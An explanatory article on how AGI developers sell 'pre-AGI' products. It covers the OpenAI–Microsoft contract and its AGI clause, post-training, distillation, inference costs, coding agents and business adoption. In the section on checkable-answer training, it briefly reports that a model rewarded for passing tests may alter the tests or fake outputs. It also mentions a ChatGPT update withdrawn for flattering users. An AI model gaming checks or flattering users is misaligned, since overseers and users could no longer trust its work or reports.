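# Commercial AI products on the way to artificial general intelligence, and their effect on the race to build it

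## What "pre-AGI technology" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it. One of them, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". While working toward AGI, these companies build and sell less capable systems that are useful for tasks such as writing software or answering customers' questions. OpenAI called such systems "pre-AGI technologies" in 2019, when it announced that it would license some of its own. The phrase covers any capability, model or tool that an AGI developer can sell before AGI exists.

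These companies mostly sell access to models. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the computation that sets the parameters by repeatedly adjusting them using huge quantities of text and other data. It can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, and the developer pays for it before the model brings in any revenue. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or do a task, and it costs money every time. Both use compute, meaning the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them.

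A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Models leave the frontier when better ones appear. In October 2020, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-3 "the most powerful language model in existence" in a text message that *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises. GPT-3 is no longer near the frontier.

There is no agreed definition of AGI, and OpenAI itself has described it in several ways. Its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fifteen months later, OpenAI (2019) described a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert and masters more fields than any one person, as if it combined the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AI "generally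 smarter than humans". Journalists' paraphrases add further variants. Fortune (2025) gives OpenAI's public definition as a system that does most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better, which excludes physical work. An AI that outperformed people at all office work but could not lift a box would meet Fortune's definition but might well not meet the Charter's.

### Licensing as a way to avoid a product

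OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory funded by donations. Its tax return for 2017 shows about $33 million in revenue and 99 employees. That summer two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, hoped to raise well over $100 million because they feared that the data centre they needed would cost that much alone. Donated computing time was limited too. The same summer, OpenAI asked Microsoft for the use of 10,000 servers to train a system for the video game Dota 2. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, quotes a Microsoft executive who thought the cost made the request "a non-starter". OpenAI went to Google for the project. In December 2018 Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who had left the board that February, told Sam Altman that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget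 it."

In a January 2018 email, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, had considered how OpenAI could fund its work. He thought its funding could never reach the scale needed to compete with Google, and that if it could not compete, publishing its research openly might only help Google for free. Turning OpenAI into a business would bring in investment, he wrote, but building a product from scratch "would steal focus" from research and take a long time, and investors might push the laboratory in the wrong directions. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, so that car sales would pay for the research.

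The merger with Tesla never happened, but the agreement that OpenAI announced with Microsoft in July 2019 was much like it, with Microsoft providing the cash instead. OpenAI had prepared for the agreement in March by setting up a for-profit company under the non-profit and capping investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first backers. Microsoft then put in $1 billion. Microsoft (2019) said that OpenAI would move its services to Microsoft's Azure cloud, the two companies would build supercomputers together, and Microsoft would become the preferred partner for commercialising the results.

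Brockman gave the reasoning in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI was producing a sequence of increasingly powerful technologies, which took a great deal of capital for computing power. The most obvious way to cover the costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so OpenAI would instead license some of its pre-AGI technologies. A licence is attractive because the licensee finds the customers and fits the model into software they will use, while the laboratory's researchers go on with the next model. Brockman also told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would not license anything if doing so ran against its mission.

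Microsoft's executives saw the deal as business. Amy Hood, the finance chief, wrote in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return on its shares. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had "got very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. With those motives, Microsoft was likely to care how fast the technology reached customers.

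The separation between research and product wore away quickly. By October 2020 Microsoft had its copy of GPT-3 to use in its own products, and OpenAI was offering access to the same model through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. According to notes that the OpenAI executive Mira Murati made in 2022, the goal that people inside the company cited most that year was a revenue target of $100 million. Altman had told the staff that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to meet the target before it made its next investment, of as much as $10 billion. OpenAI enlarged its sales team. This account relies on a selection of documents that Musk's lawyers filed to show that OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose, so the documents are one-sided, but Murati confirmed the link between the target and the investment under oath.

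ChatGPT followed in November 2022, as what Altman called a "research preview" of existing technology. By mid-January Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was texting to ask when the paid version would start, and on 1 February 2023 OpenAI began charging $20 a month. Licensing had delayed a consumer product by about three and a half years, and Microsoft, which had supplied the capital, was among those pressing for one. A few laboratories still decline to sell anything, for much the reason that Brockman gave in 2019. OpenAI has dropped that argument. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that "we need to build products" so that people can explore what AI makes possible.

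### A contract that had to define AGI

A licence for pre-AGI technology needs a rule for when the technology stops being pre-AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract, which became public this year as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, took its definition of AGI almost word for word from the Charter. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter uses the plural "systems". The change may be accidental, but it could matter in borderline cases, since a set of specialised models that together covered most work might meet the Charter's definition but not the contract's.

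Under OpenAI's structure, as VentureBeat described it in November 2023, the six members of the non-profit's board would determine when the company had "attained AGI". An AGI system would fall outside Microsoft's intellectual property licences and other commercial terms, "which only apply to pre-AGI technology". Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was "unusual" for a board to decide something so specific. He saw no legal obstacle, but he saw the potential for a "big dispute" because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with the non-profit's mission.

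The wording left room for such a dispute. "Most" work could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages, and these give different answers. The value of a kind of work also falls once machines do it cheaply, so less work would count as economically valuable as the systems improved. OpenAI did not expect a sudden jump that everyone would recognise; it had written in February 2023 that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". Somebody would have to choose the point, and the party with the right to choose stood to gain from choosing early. Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2025, reportedly worried about a premature declaration for this reason, and Fortune describes the right to declare AGI as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights.

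In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial test for AGI in a 2023 agreement. According to a summary of that report quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this sum as an addition to the Charter-style definition, so a system would have to meet both conditions. All that is publicly known about the test comes from The Information's account of documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

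A profit threshold is harder to check than it seems, because the ability to generate profits is a forecast, and the parties could have argued over a forecast as easily as over the meaning of "most economically valuable work". The threshold is also a poor way to recognise a general intelligence. A popular assistant could in principle earn $100 billion while doing most jobs worse than people do, and a system better than every human expert could earn far less if running it cost more than customers would pay. The threshold did protect the investors, because the licence would hold until OpenAI had something capable of paying them in full. OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

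The terms changed again in October 2025, when a restructuring turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and left Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27 percent. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made, but did not give the panel's members or criteria. Little still depended on the verdict, because most of the 2019 licence's restriction to pre-AGI technology had gone. If the panel had confirmed AGI in 2027, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. But it would have kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and that licence now included models built after AGI. It would also have kept the model weights (the trained parameters)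 and the inference code, which are most of what a company needs to run a model as a product.

The same agreement gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI itself, which The Decoder noted had been barred until 2030. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds, set well above what developers were then using to train the leading models. Compute can be measured by counting chips and hours, but nobody has agreed on how to measure generality.

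On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft declared that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, "remains the same". Two months later they rewrote the agreement. Under the terms Microsoft published on 27 April, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells.

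Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed the clause through OpenAI's public statements, takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause has ended. The announcement does not mention AGI, so this is an inference, but it is a strong one because none of the published terms still depends on what OpenAI's systems can do. After seven years of trying to tie their contract to the arrival of AGI, the two companies used dates instead. If a panel confirmed AGI in 2027 under these terms, the payments would still continue until 2030 or until they reached the cap.

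"Pre-AGI" is therefore a loose description of what developers sell while they try to build AGI, and it raises two questions. The first is how the search for general intelligence produces technology that people will pay for, when a trained model is not yet a product and most buyers have no interest in AGI. The second is whether selling that technology changes how fast laboratories work, what research they choose to do, and how much care they take. In 2019 Brockman assumed that the licence could bring in money without changing the research. The revenue target of 2022 is one reason to doubt this. Another is that developers now use their products to build the next ones. OpenAI expects AI that does AI research to become "the determining factor of the pace of progress" within a few years.

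## How a frontier model becomes a product

A new model starts with pretraining, a long computation that gives it general ability. The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually followed, the loss for that token is −log p, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over trillions of tokens. Predicting the next token in a legal brief takes different knowledge from predicting it in a Python program, so a single run trained on both produces some ability in each. Companies used to train separate models for tasks such as translation and sorting complaints, but a developer can now spread the large cost of pretraining over every market it can reach afterwards.

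A pretrained model is a poor product because it continues text, and a likely continuation of a question is another question. GPT-3's early customers got useful answers from it by putting a few solved examples into each request, so that the right answer became the most likely continuation, but few buyers would go to that trouble.

### Training on preferences and on checkable answers

Post-training is further training that turns the text predictor into a useful assistant. Developers usually begin with good answers that people have written, and then move on to comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same request, A and B, and picks the better one. The developer trains a separate reward model to give each answer a score r, so that the formula

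P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

matches the choices people made. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance; a lead of two points means 88 percent. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Without the penalty, the assistant tends to find odd answers that score well only because the reward model has never met anything like them.

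OpenAI tried post-training on GPT-3 in its InstructGPT experiments of 2022. Raters preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Post-training even the largest version took less than 2 percent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. ChatGPT, released later that year, used nearly the same method.

Raters' judgement limits how well preference training works. People reward answers that look right, even if they are wrong, and answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much.

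Some tasks need no rater, because a program can mark a mathematics answer or run tests on a piece of code. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Models trained this way, which developers call reasoning models, learn to work at length before answering and to go back over their mistakes without being shown how. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. Every model in its data that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

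One weakness of this method is that the model learns to satisfy the marking program. A model rewarded for passing tests may alter the tests, or write code that returns the expected outputs and does nothing else. Most office work, such as writing a negotiating plan, also has no program that can mark it.

### Smaller models and cheaper inference

The resulting model is expensive to run, and most requests are easy. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In the version that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google published in 2015, the student minimises

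L = (1 − α) · [−log q(y)] + α · T² · KL(p_T ‖ q_T)

Here y is the correct token and q(y) is the probability the student gave it, so the first term is the ordinary training loss. The second term, KL, measures how far the student's probabilities, q_T, are from the teacher's, p_T. It equals the sum of p_T · log(p_T / q_T) over all possible tokens, and is zero when the two agree. The temperature T flattens both sets of probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for more, T² keeps the second term from shrinking as T rises, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The student benefits because the teacher's probabilities contain more information than the text. After "The capital of Australia is", the text gives only one word, while a teacher might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 6 percent and almost nothing to "purple", which shows the student that some wrong answers are more plausible than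 others.

Many developers skip the probabilities and train the student on answers written by the teacher. Because this requires only the answers, a company can do it with a competitor's model through an API. Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and sells the Claude models, has added a safeguard against such copying, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

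Distillation is one way to spend more on training in order to spend less on answering requests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using ten to a hundred times more compute for training can cut inference compute roughly tenfold. Suppose a model costs $10 million to train and $1 billion to run for its customers. Spending thirty times as much on training, $300 million, would cut the running cost to about $100 million and save about $600 million overall. With only a few customers, the extra training would cost more than it saved. The student does well on the kinds of request that the teacher answered for it and worse on others. It also copies the teacher's mistakes, and a small model has less room for obscure facts.

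Engineers can also make the same model cheaper to run by quantising it, which means storing each parameter with fewer digits. A model with 100 billion parameters fills 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller version fits on fewer chips and runs faster, since a chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Rounding the parameters introduces errors, which may not show in a short answer but can matter over a long task.

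Speculative decoding makes a large model generate text faster. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which takes little longer than producing a single token. If the large model gives a guessed token probability p and the draft model gave it q, the system keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. When it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability the draft model understated, in proportion to p − q. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone. With four guesses at a time and an 80 percent chance of keeping each, a pass yields about 3.4 tokens on average. On text that the draft model predicts badly, most of the guesses are discarded.

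A third saving, caching, stores the results of processing a text so that the model doesn't have to process it again. The more often the same text recurs, the more caching saves, and in an agent text recurs constantly.

### Tools and the agent loop

If an assistant can only write text, the user has to carry out its advice. Developers therefore give models tools, which are programs that a model can call by writing a request in a fixed format, for instance to search the web or run a command. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with such tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the user's machine and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call. If the reply is a tool call, the software runs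 the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which may take hundreds of calls.

Engineers call the software that runs the loop a harness, and much of its work is keeping costs down. The harness sends the whole history back to the model at every step, so the amount of text to process grows with the square of the number of steps. If an agent starts with a 20,000-token prompt and adds 2,000 tokens at each of 50 calls, the model receives 3.45 million tokens over the whole job, though only 118,000 are new. At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* for Claude Opus 5.5, the input would cost $13.80 without caching and about $1.26 with it.

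The cache works only if each prompt begins with exactly the same text as the one before. Bolin describes a bug that made Codex list its tools in an inconsistent order, so the prompts stopped matching and the savings disappeared. The harness must also keep the conversation within the context window, the most text a model can handle at once. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which can lose details.

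The harness affects both what the model can do and what it costs. Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with a harness OpenAI had made for it. With the test's default harness it scored 62.7 percent. The run with OpenAI's harness also cost less, $19,000 against $26,000, because that harness kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, which let the model build on earlier work.

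Giving a model tools also means its mistakes have consequences. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, but Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover third-party tools.

### One research programme, many prices

Developers sell the results as a range. Anthropic's current models cost the following per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Intended use |
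|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | Sorting, extracting, routing |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | Balance of speed and intelligence |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | Long coding and office tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | The hardest reasoning and longest tasks |

The top model's input and output cost 80 times as much per token as the bottom one's. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at the same input and output prices as Fable and Sonnet respectively, so the two companies are probably watching each other's price lists. But Astra's cached input costs $0.40, twice Fable's rate. Customers can also vary the price of a single model. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait and double for output that arrives up to two and a half times as fast. An effort setting controls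 how much the model reasons before it answers.

A wide range of effort settings makes it easy to choose badly. The Decoder warns that higher effort can cost more and perform worse. Deloitte's consulting arm found that, in its code reviews, Opus 5.5 caught 72 percent of known bugs at its lowest effort, while the older Opus 5 caught 56 percent at high effort.

### Why a small gain can open a market

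Whether a model can do a task often depends less on the quality of its best work than on how rarely it fails. If a task takes 20 steps and every step must succeed, a model that is 95 percent reliable at each step finishes the task with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. A model that is 99 percent reliable makes one-fifth as many errors per step and finishes 82 percent of the time. If each attempt costs $5, including checking, and the customer retries after each failure, a finished task costs on average $5 divided by the chance of success, or about $14 with the first model and $6 with the second. A business that pays a person $10 for the same task would therefore save money with the second model but not the first.

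Greater reliability at each step makes longer tasks worth attempting. A model that succeeds at 99 percent of steps completes a 100-step task about as often as a model that succeeds at 95 percent completes a 20-step task.

Cheaper inference helps this customer much less. If $4 of the $5 pays for the person who checks the work and $1 pays for the model, a tenfold fall in the price of inference cuts the cost of an attempt to $4.10, and a finished task from the 95 percent model still costs more than $11. An agent that can check its own work would save the customer more. If it caught and repaired half its errors as it went, its reliability would rise from 95 to 97.5 percent, its chance of success would rise to 60 percent, and the cost of a finished task would fall to about $8.

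The calculation assumes that failures are random and that the checker notices them, and neither is quite true. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge will fail at the same point every time, so retries only add to the bill, and an error the checker misses may cost far more than $5. Even so, recent scores fit the pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the new model with Fable 5.1, which came out in September. The score rose from 65.6 to 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, and from 17.9 to 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a set of whole freelance projects. Other things changed between the two models, and the score on one test of office work rose by less than five points, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

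### Coding agents

Programming is an example of the whole sequence, and its first product avoided the reliability problem. GPT-3 had learned a little programming from the code in its training text. OpenAI then trained Codex, a smaller related model with 12 billion parameters, on public code from the hosting site GitHub. (It later reused the name for its agent.) On 164 short programming problems in 2021, GPT-3 solved none and Codex solved 28.8 percent on the first try. When Codex had 100 tries per problem, it produced at least one correct solution for 70.2 percent of them.

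GitHub was able to sell Copilot, a program that was wrong seven times in ten, because its mistakes were easy to discard. Copilot suggested the next line or function inside the programmer's editor, and the programmer pressed a key to accept it or kept typing. Rejecting a bad suggestion took a second or two, and no suggestion depended on a long series of others being right.

Agents had to be reliable over many steps. Claude Code arrived in early 2025 and OpenAI's Codex agent that April, and coding agents have since become the model-makers' largest source of business, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports. Most of the agents' skill came from the general model, which knew programming languages and could interpret error messages and follow loosely worded requests. A model can also improve at tasks its developer has not trained it for. Anthropic deliberately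 avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, yet the model improved substantially at them as its general capabilities grew, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*.

Developers added some of the skill on purpose. Programming suits training on checkable answers better than almost any other trade because programmers already write tests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub, and worse on a test that involved images. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models for code.

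The rest is part of the product. Codex comes with a command tool, a planning tool, rules about when to ask the user's permission, and separate written instructions for each model. Anthropic's harness for Claude Code can now split a job among hundreds of copies of the model and verify their work. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's example of moving hundreds of thousands of lines of code to a new system, with the project's existing tests as the standard to meet. The tests serve as the cheap checker in the calculation above. Few other occupations already have one, which is a large part of why coding agents came first.

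These sessions have lengthened, according to Anthropic's usage figures. Between March and September 2026, the model's working time per instruction in Claude Code grew 3.3 times, the text processed per request grew 2.6 times, and interruptions fell by 68 percent. Diario TI's *Anthropic reduce el costo de Claude Opus 5.5 para sesiones largas* cautions that Anthropic did not give the number of sessions or the kinds of user these figures cover. In one early test, Opus 5.5 audited and repaired a 200,000-line codebase in under three hours, a job that had taken Opus 5 more than 20 hours.

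### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute required to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They assume that capability C depends on training compute F as C = k · log F + b, where b stands for the quality of the methods. They estimate k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models and find that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the required compute falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This estimate is uncertain, since the three families give quite different values of k and the results range from no saving to a fiftyfold saving. It also concerns training compute, which customers never see.

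*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the price of running each model on a test by multiplying the tokens it used by the cheapest price on offer at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year on tests of science and mathematics. The average fall was similar on the software test, but that estimate rests on only 13 data points, too few to show that the price fell at all. Prices fell fastest for the highest scores, at 31-fold a year on the science questions, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest band. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall a year to better methods, including distillation, and the rest to better chips and stiffer competition.

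*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites earlier estimates that token prices fall ninefold to 900-fold a year. Newer models often use many more tokens on the same task, so a fall in the token price can overstate the saving or hide an increase in the cost of the task. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 percent more per task than Opus 4.6 at identical token prices.

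In 2026 the cost per task has mostly fallen faster than list prices. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5's tokens cost 20 percent less than Opus 5's but that, according to Anthropic, typical work costs about 40 percent less because the model also uses fewer tokens. Fable 5.1 kept its predecessor's base prices of $10 and $50 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) but cut the charge for cached input by 75 percent, and typical work became about 25 percent cheaper. Anthropic's share prospectus attributes both savings to lower prices and greater efficiency, achieved "while preserving our margins" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

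Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 cost 60 percent less per token and did better on all but one of the measures in Anthropic's comparison. Prices fall in jumps like this, so a yearly rate extrapolated from a single drop would be unreliable. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced prices of $5 and $25, and Opus 5.5, a far stronger model than either, cost $4 and $20.

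The cost of using the best available model has not fallen in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because gaining the last few points took larger models and much longer reasoning. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the record costs ten times more. As Opus became cheaper, Anthropic introduced the Fable line above it, at twice the price of Opus 5.

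## How new capabilities enter existing software and businesses

A better model has no effect until somebody uses it, and most of the work it could do already involves established software, staff and habits. New capabilities enter in one of three ways. Engineers can replace one part of a running system, a software company can add a feature to a program that people already use, or an organisation can give a job to an agent and reorganise its staff around it. Users may never notice a replaced part, whereas reorganising staff can take years. That difference accounts for much of the adoption lag, the delay between a capability existing and organisations using it productively.

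### Replacing one part of a running system

In October 2019 Google added BERT, a language model it had developed, to the system that ranks its search results. It expected the model to improve about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. People did not have to change how they searched.

Google now also uses models to design the parts. AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, starts with a working program and an evaluator, a second program that scores proposed replacements. The agent puts some earlier versions into a prompt for two Gemini models, which suggest changes to the code. The faster model tries many ideas, and the stronger one makes fewer, better suggestions. The evaluator runs and scores each new version, and an evolutionary algorithm picks the versions that go into the next prompt.

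AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. The rule helps decide which job goes to which machine, which matters because a machine that runs out of memory while half its processors are idle wastes those processors. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide and had already been running for more than a year. The rule is simple, ordinary code, so engineers can read and debug it.

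A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) added results from storage systems and from customers of Google's cloud business:

| Where | What AlphaEvolve changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Borg | Rule for placing jobs | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |
| Gemini training | Way of splitting a large matrix multiplication | That step 23% faster, training time down 1% |
| FlashAttention, a core routine in language models | Low-level chip instructions | Up to 32.5% faster |
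| Google's own AI chips | Unnecessary bits removed from an arithmetic circuit | No figure given |
| Cache management | Rules for what to discard | Found in two days instead of months |
| Spanner, a database | Rules for merging stored data | 20% less surplus writing |
| Compiled software | Compiler strategy | Nearly 9% less storage |
| Klarna, payments | One of its largest models | Training speed doubled |
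| Schrödinger, drug and materials software | Models of the forces between atoms | About four times faster |
| FM Logistic | Routes | 10.4% more efficient |
| WPP, advertising | Parts of its campaign models | 10% more accurate |

A large improvement to one part of a system can be a small improvement to the whole. Making a matrix step in Gemini's training 23 percent faster cut that step's running time by about 19 percent but total training time by only 1 percent, so the step must have taken about a twentieth of the total. FM Logistic saved more than 15,000 kilometres a year, but the routes must have totalled only about 145,000 kilometres, which is little for an international logistics company. Still, replacing a part benefits everything that runs on the system at once, and nobody has to persuade or retrain the users. Optimising a step like the one in Gemini's training also used to take experts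 weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

The method needs an automated evaluator, as does training on checkable answers, and mathematics provides one. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, and it matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of them and beat it in 20 percent. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also found an arrangement of 593 spheres that touch a central one in 11 dimensions. In a power-grid planning problem, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14 percent to over 88 percent. It cut errors in detecting DNA variants by 30 percent, improved predictions of natural-disaster risk by 5 percent, and designed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. Google Cloud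 now offers AlphaEvolve to customers, who must supply their own evaluator.

### Adding a feature to familiar software

When a new feature is added to a program people already know, they still have to decide when to use it and whether to trust it. Some of the best measurements of how such features affect work come from customer support. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support workers whose chat software gained an assistant that suggested replies during conversations. Workers could send, edit or ignore the suggestions. The company introduced the assistant to different teams at different times, so the economists could compare workers who had it with workers who were still waiting. Those with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most, while the best and most experienced workers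 got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. This is probably because the model was trained on successful conversations, so its suggestions gave novices the habits of good workers but offered little that those good workers didn't already know.

The effect on general office work is smaller. Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft and three colleagues ran a six-month randomised trial of the AI assistant in Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs, with 7,137 workers at 66 companies. In the second half of the trial, workers who used the assistant spent about two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers found no change in how much work people did or which tasks they took on. Workers can answer email faster on their own, but cutting out a meeting or moving a task to another team requires colleagues to change too. Similarly, frequent users of AI in a Gallup survey said they spent less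 time searching and writing, while most saw no change in collaboration (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

AI features can spread quickly through existing software because the software company integrates them once for all its customers. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) describes a survey of owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme. Among those who used AI, 86 percent used separate chatbots, 54 percent used features built into software such as QuickBooks and Microsoft 365, and only 18 percent used agents. These owners are probably keener on new tools than most, since they had signed up for business training.

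A feature in a product as large as Google search can also affect businesses that have no say in it, including websites that lose visitors. Google began putting AI-written summaries above its search results in 2024. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, who clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of searches that showed a summary and 15 percent of those that did not. Some of that difference may come from the type of question, since Google is more likely to show a summary when a short answer is enough.

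### Reorganising work around an agent

Klarna, the Swedish payments company in the table above, changed its customer service more thoroughly in early 2024, when it let an assistant built on OpenAI's technology answer customers directly. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and Klarna estimated that it did the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes before, and repeat enquiries fell by 25 percent. Klarna had to give the software authority to settle problems, connect it to customers' accounts and arrange for people to take over the conversations it could not finish.

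The fall from 11 minutes to two is misleading if the assistant handled the simple questions and people handled the difficult ones. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that service had got worse as a result. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again, so that customers could always reach a person. The support workers in the economists' study could discard a bad suggestion before the customer saw it, but Klarna lost that check when it saved money by taking the worker out of the conversation.

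Large companies are more likely than smaller ones to be scaling up AI agents. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. Fixed costs are one likely reason. If redesigning a process costs $2 million and saves $500 a year per employee, a company with 10,000 employees recovers the cost in about five months, while a company with 200 needs 20 years.

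### Why the gains come late

Factories had a similar experience with electricity. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the machines through the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. Manufacturers gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and could lay out the floor in the order of the work. The economist Paul David, who compared electric motors with computers in 1990, dated the jump in American manufacturing productivity to the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations opened.

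In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a technology as *general-purpose* if many industries can use it, it keeps improving, and it makes its users' own innovations more productive. In their model, a supplier chooses the quality of the technology, and each industry that uses it chooses how much to invest in its own innovations. Better technology makes those innovations more valuable, and more investment in them enlarges the market for better technology. Both sides invest too little, because each pays the whole cost of its own investment but shares the benefit with the other.

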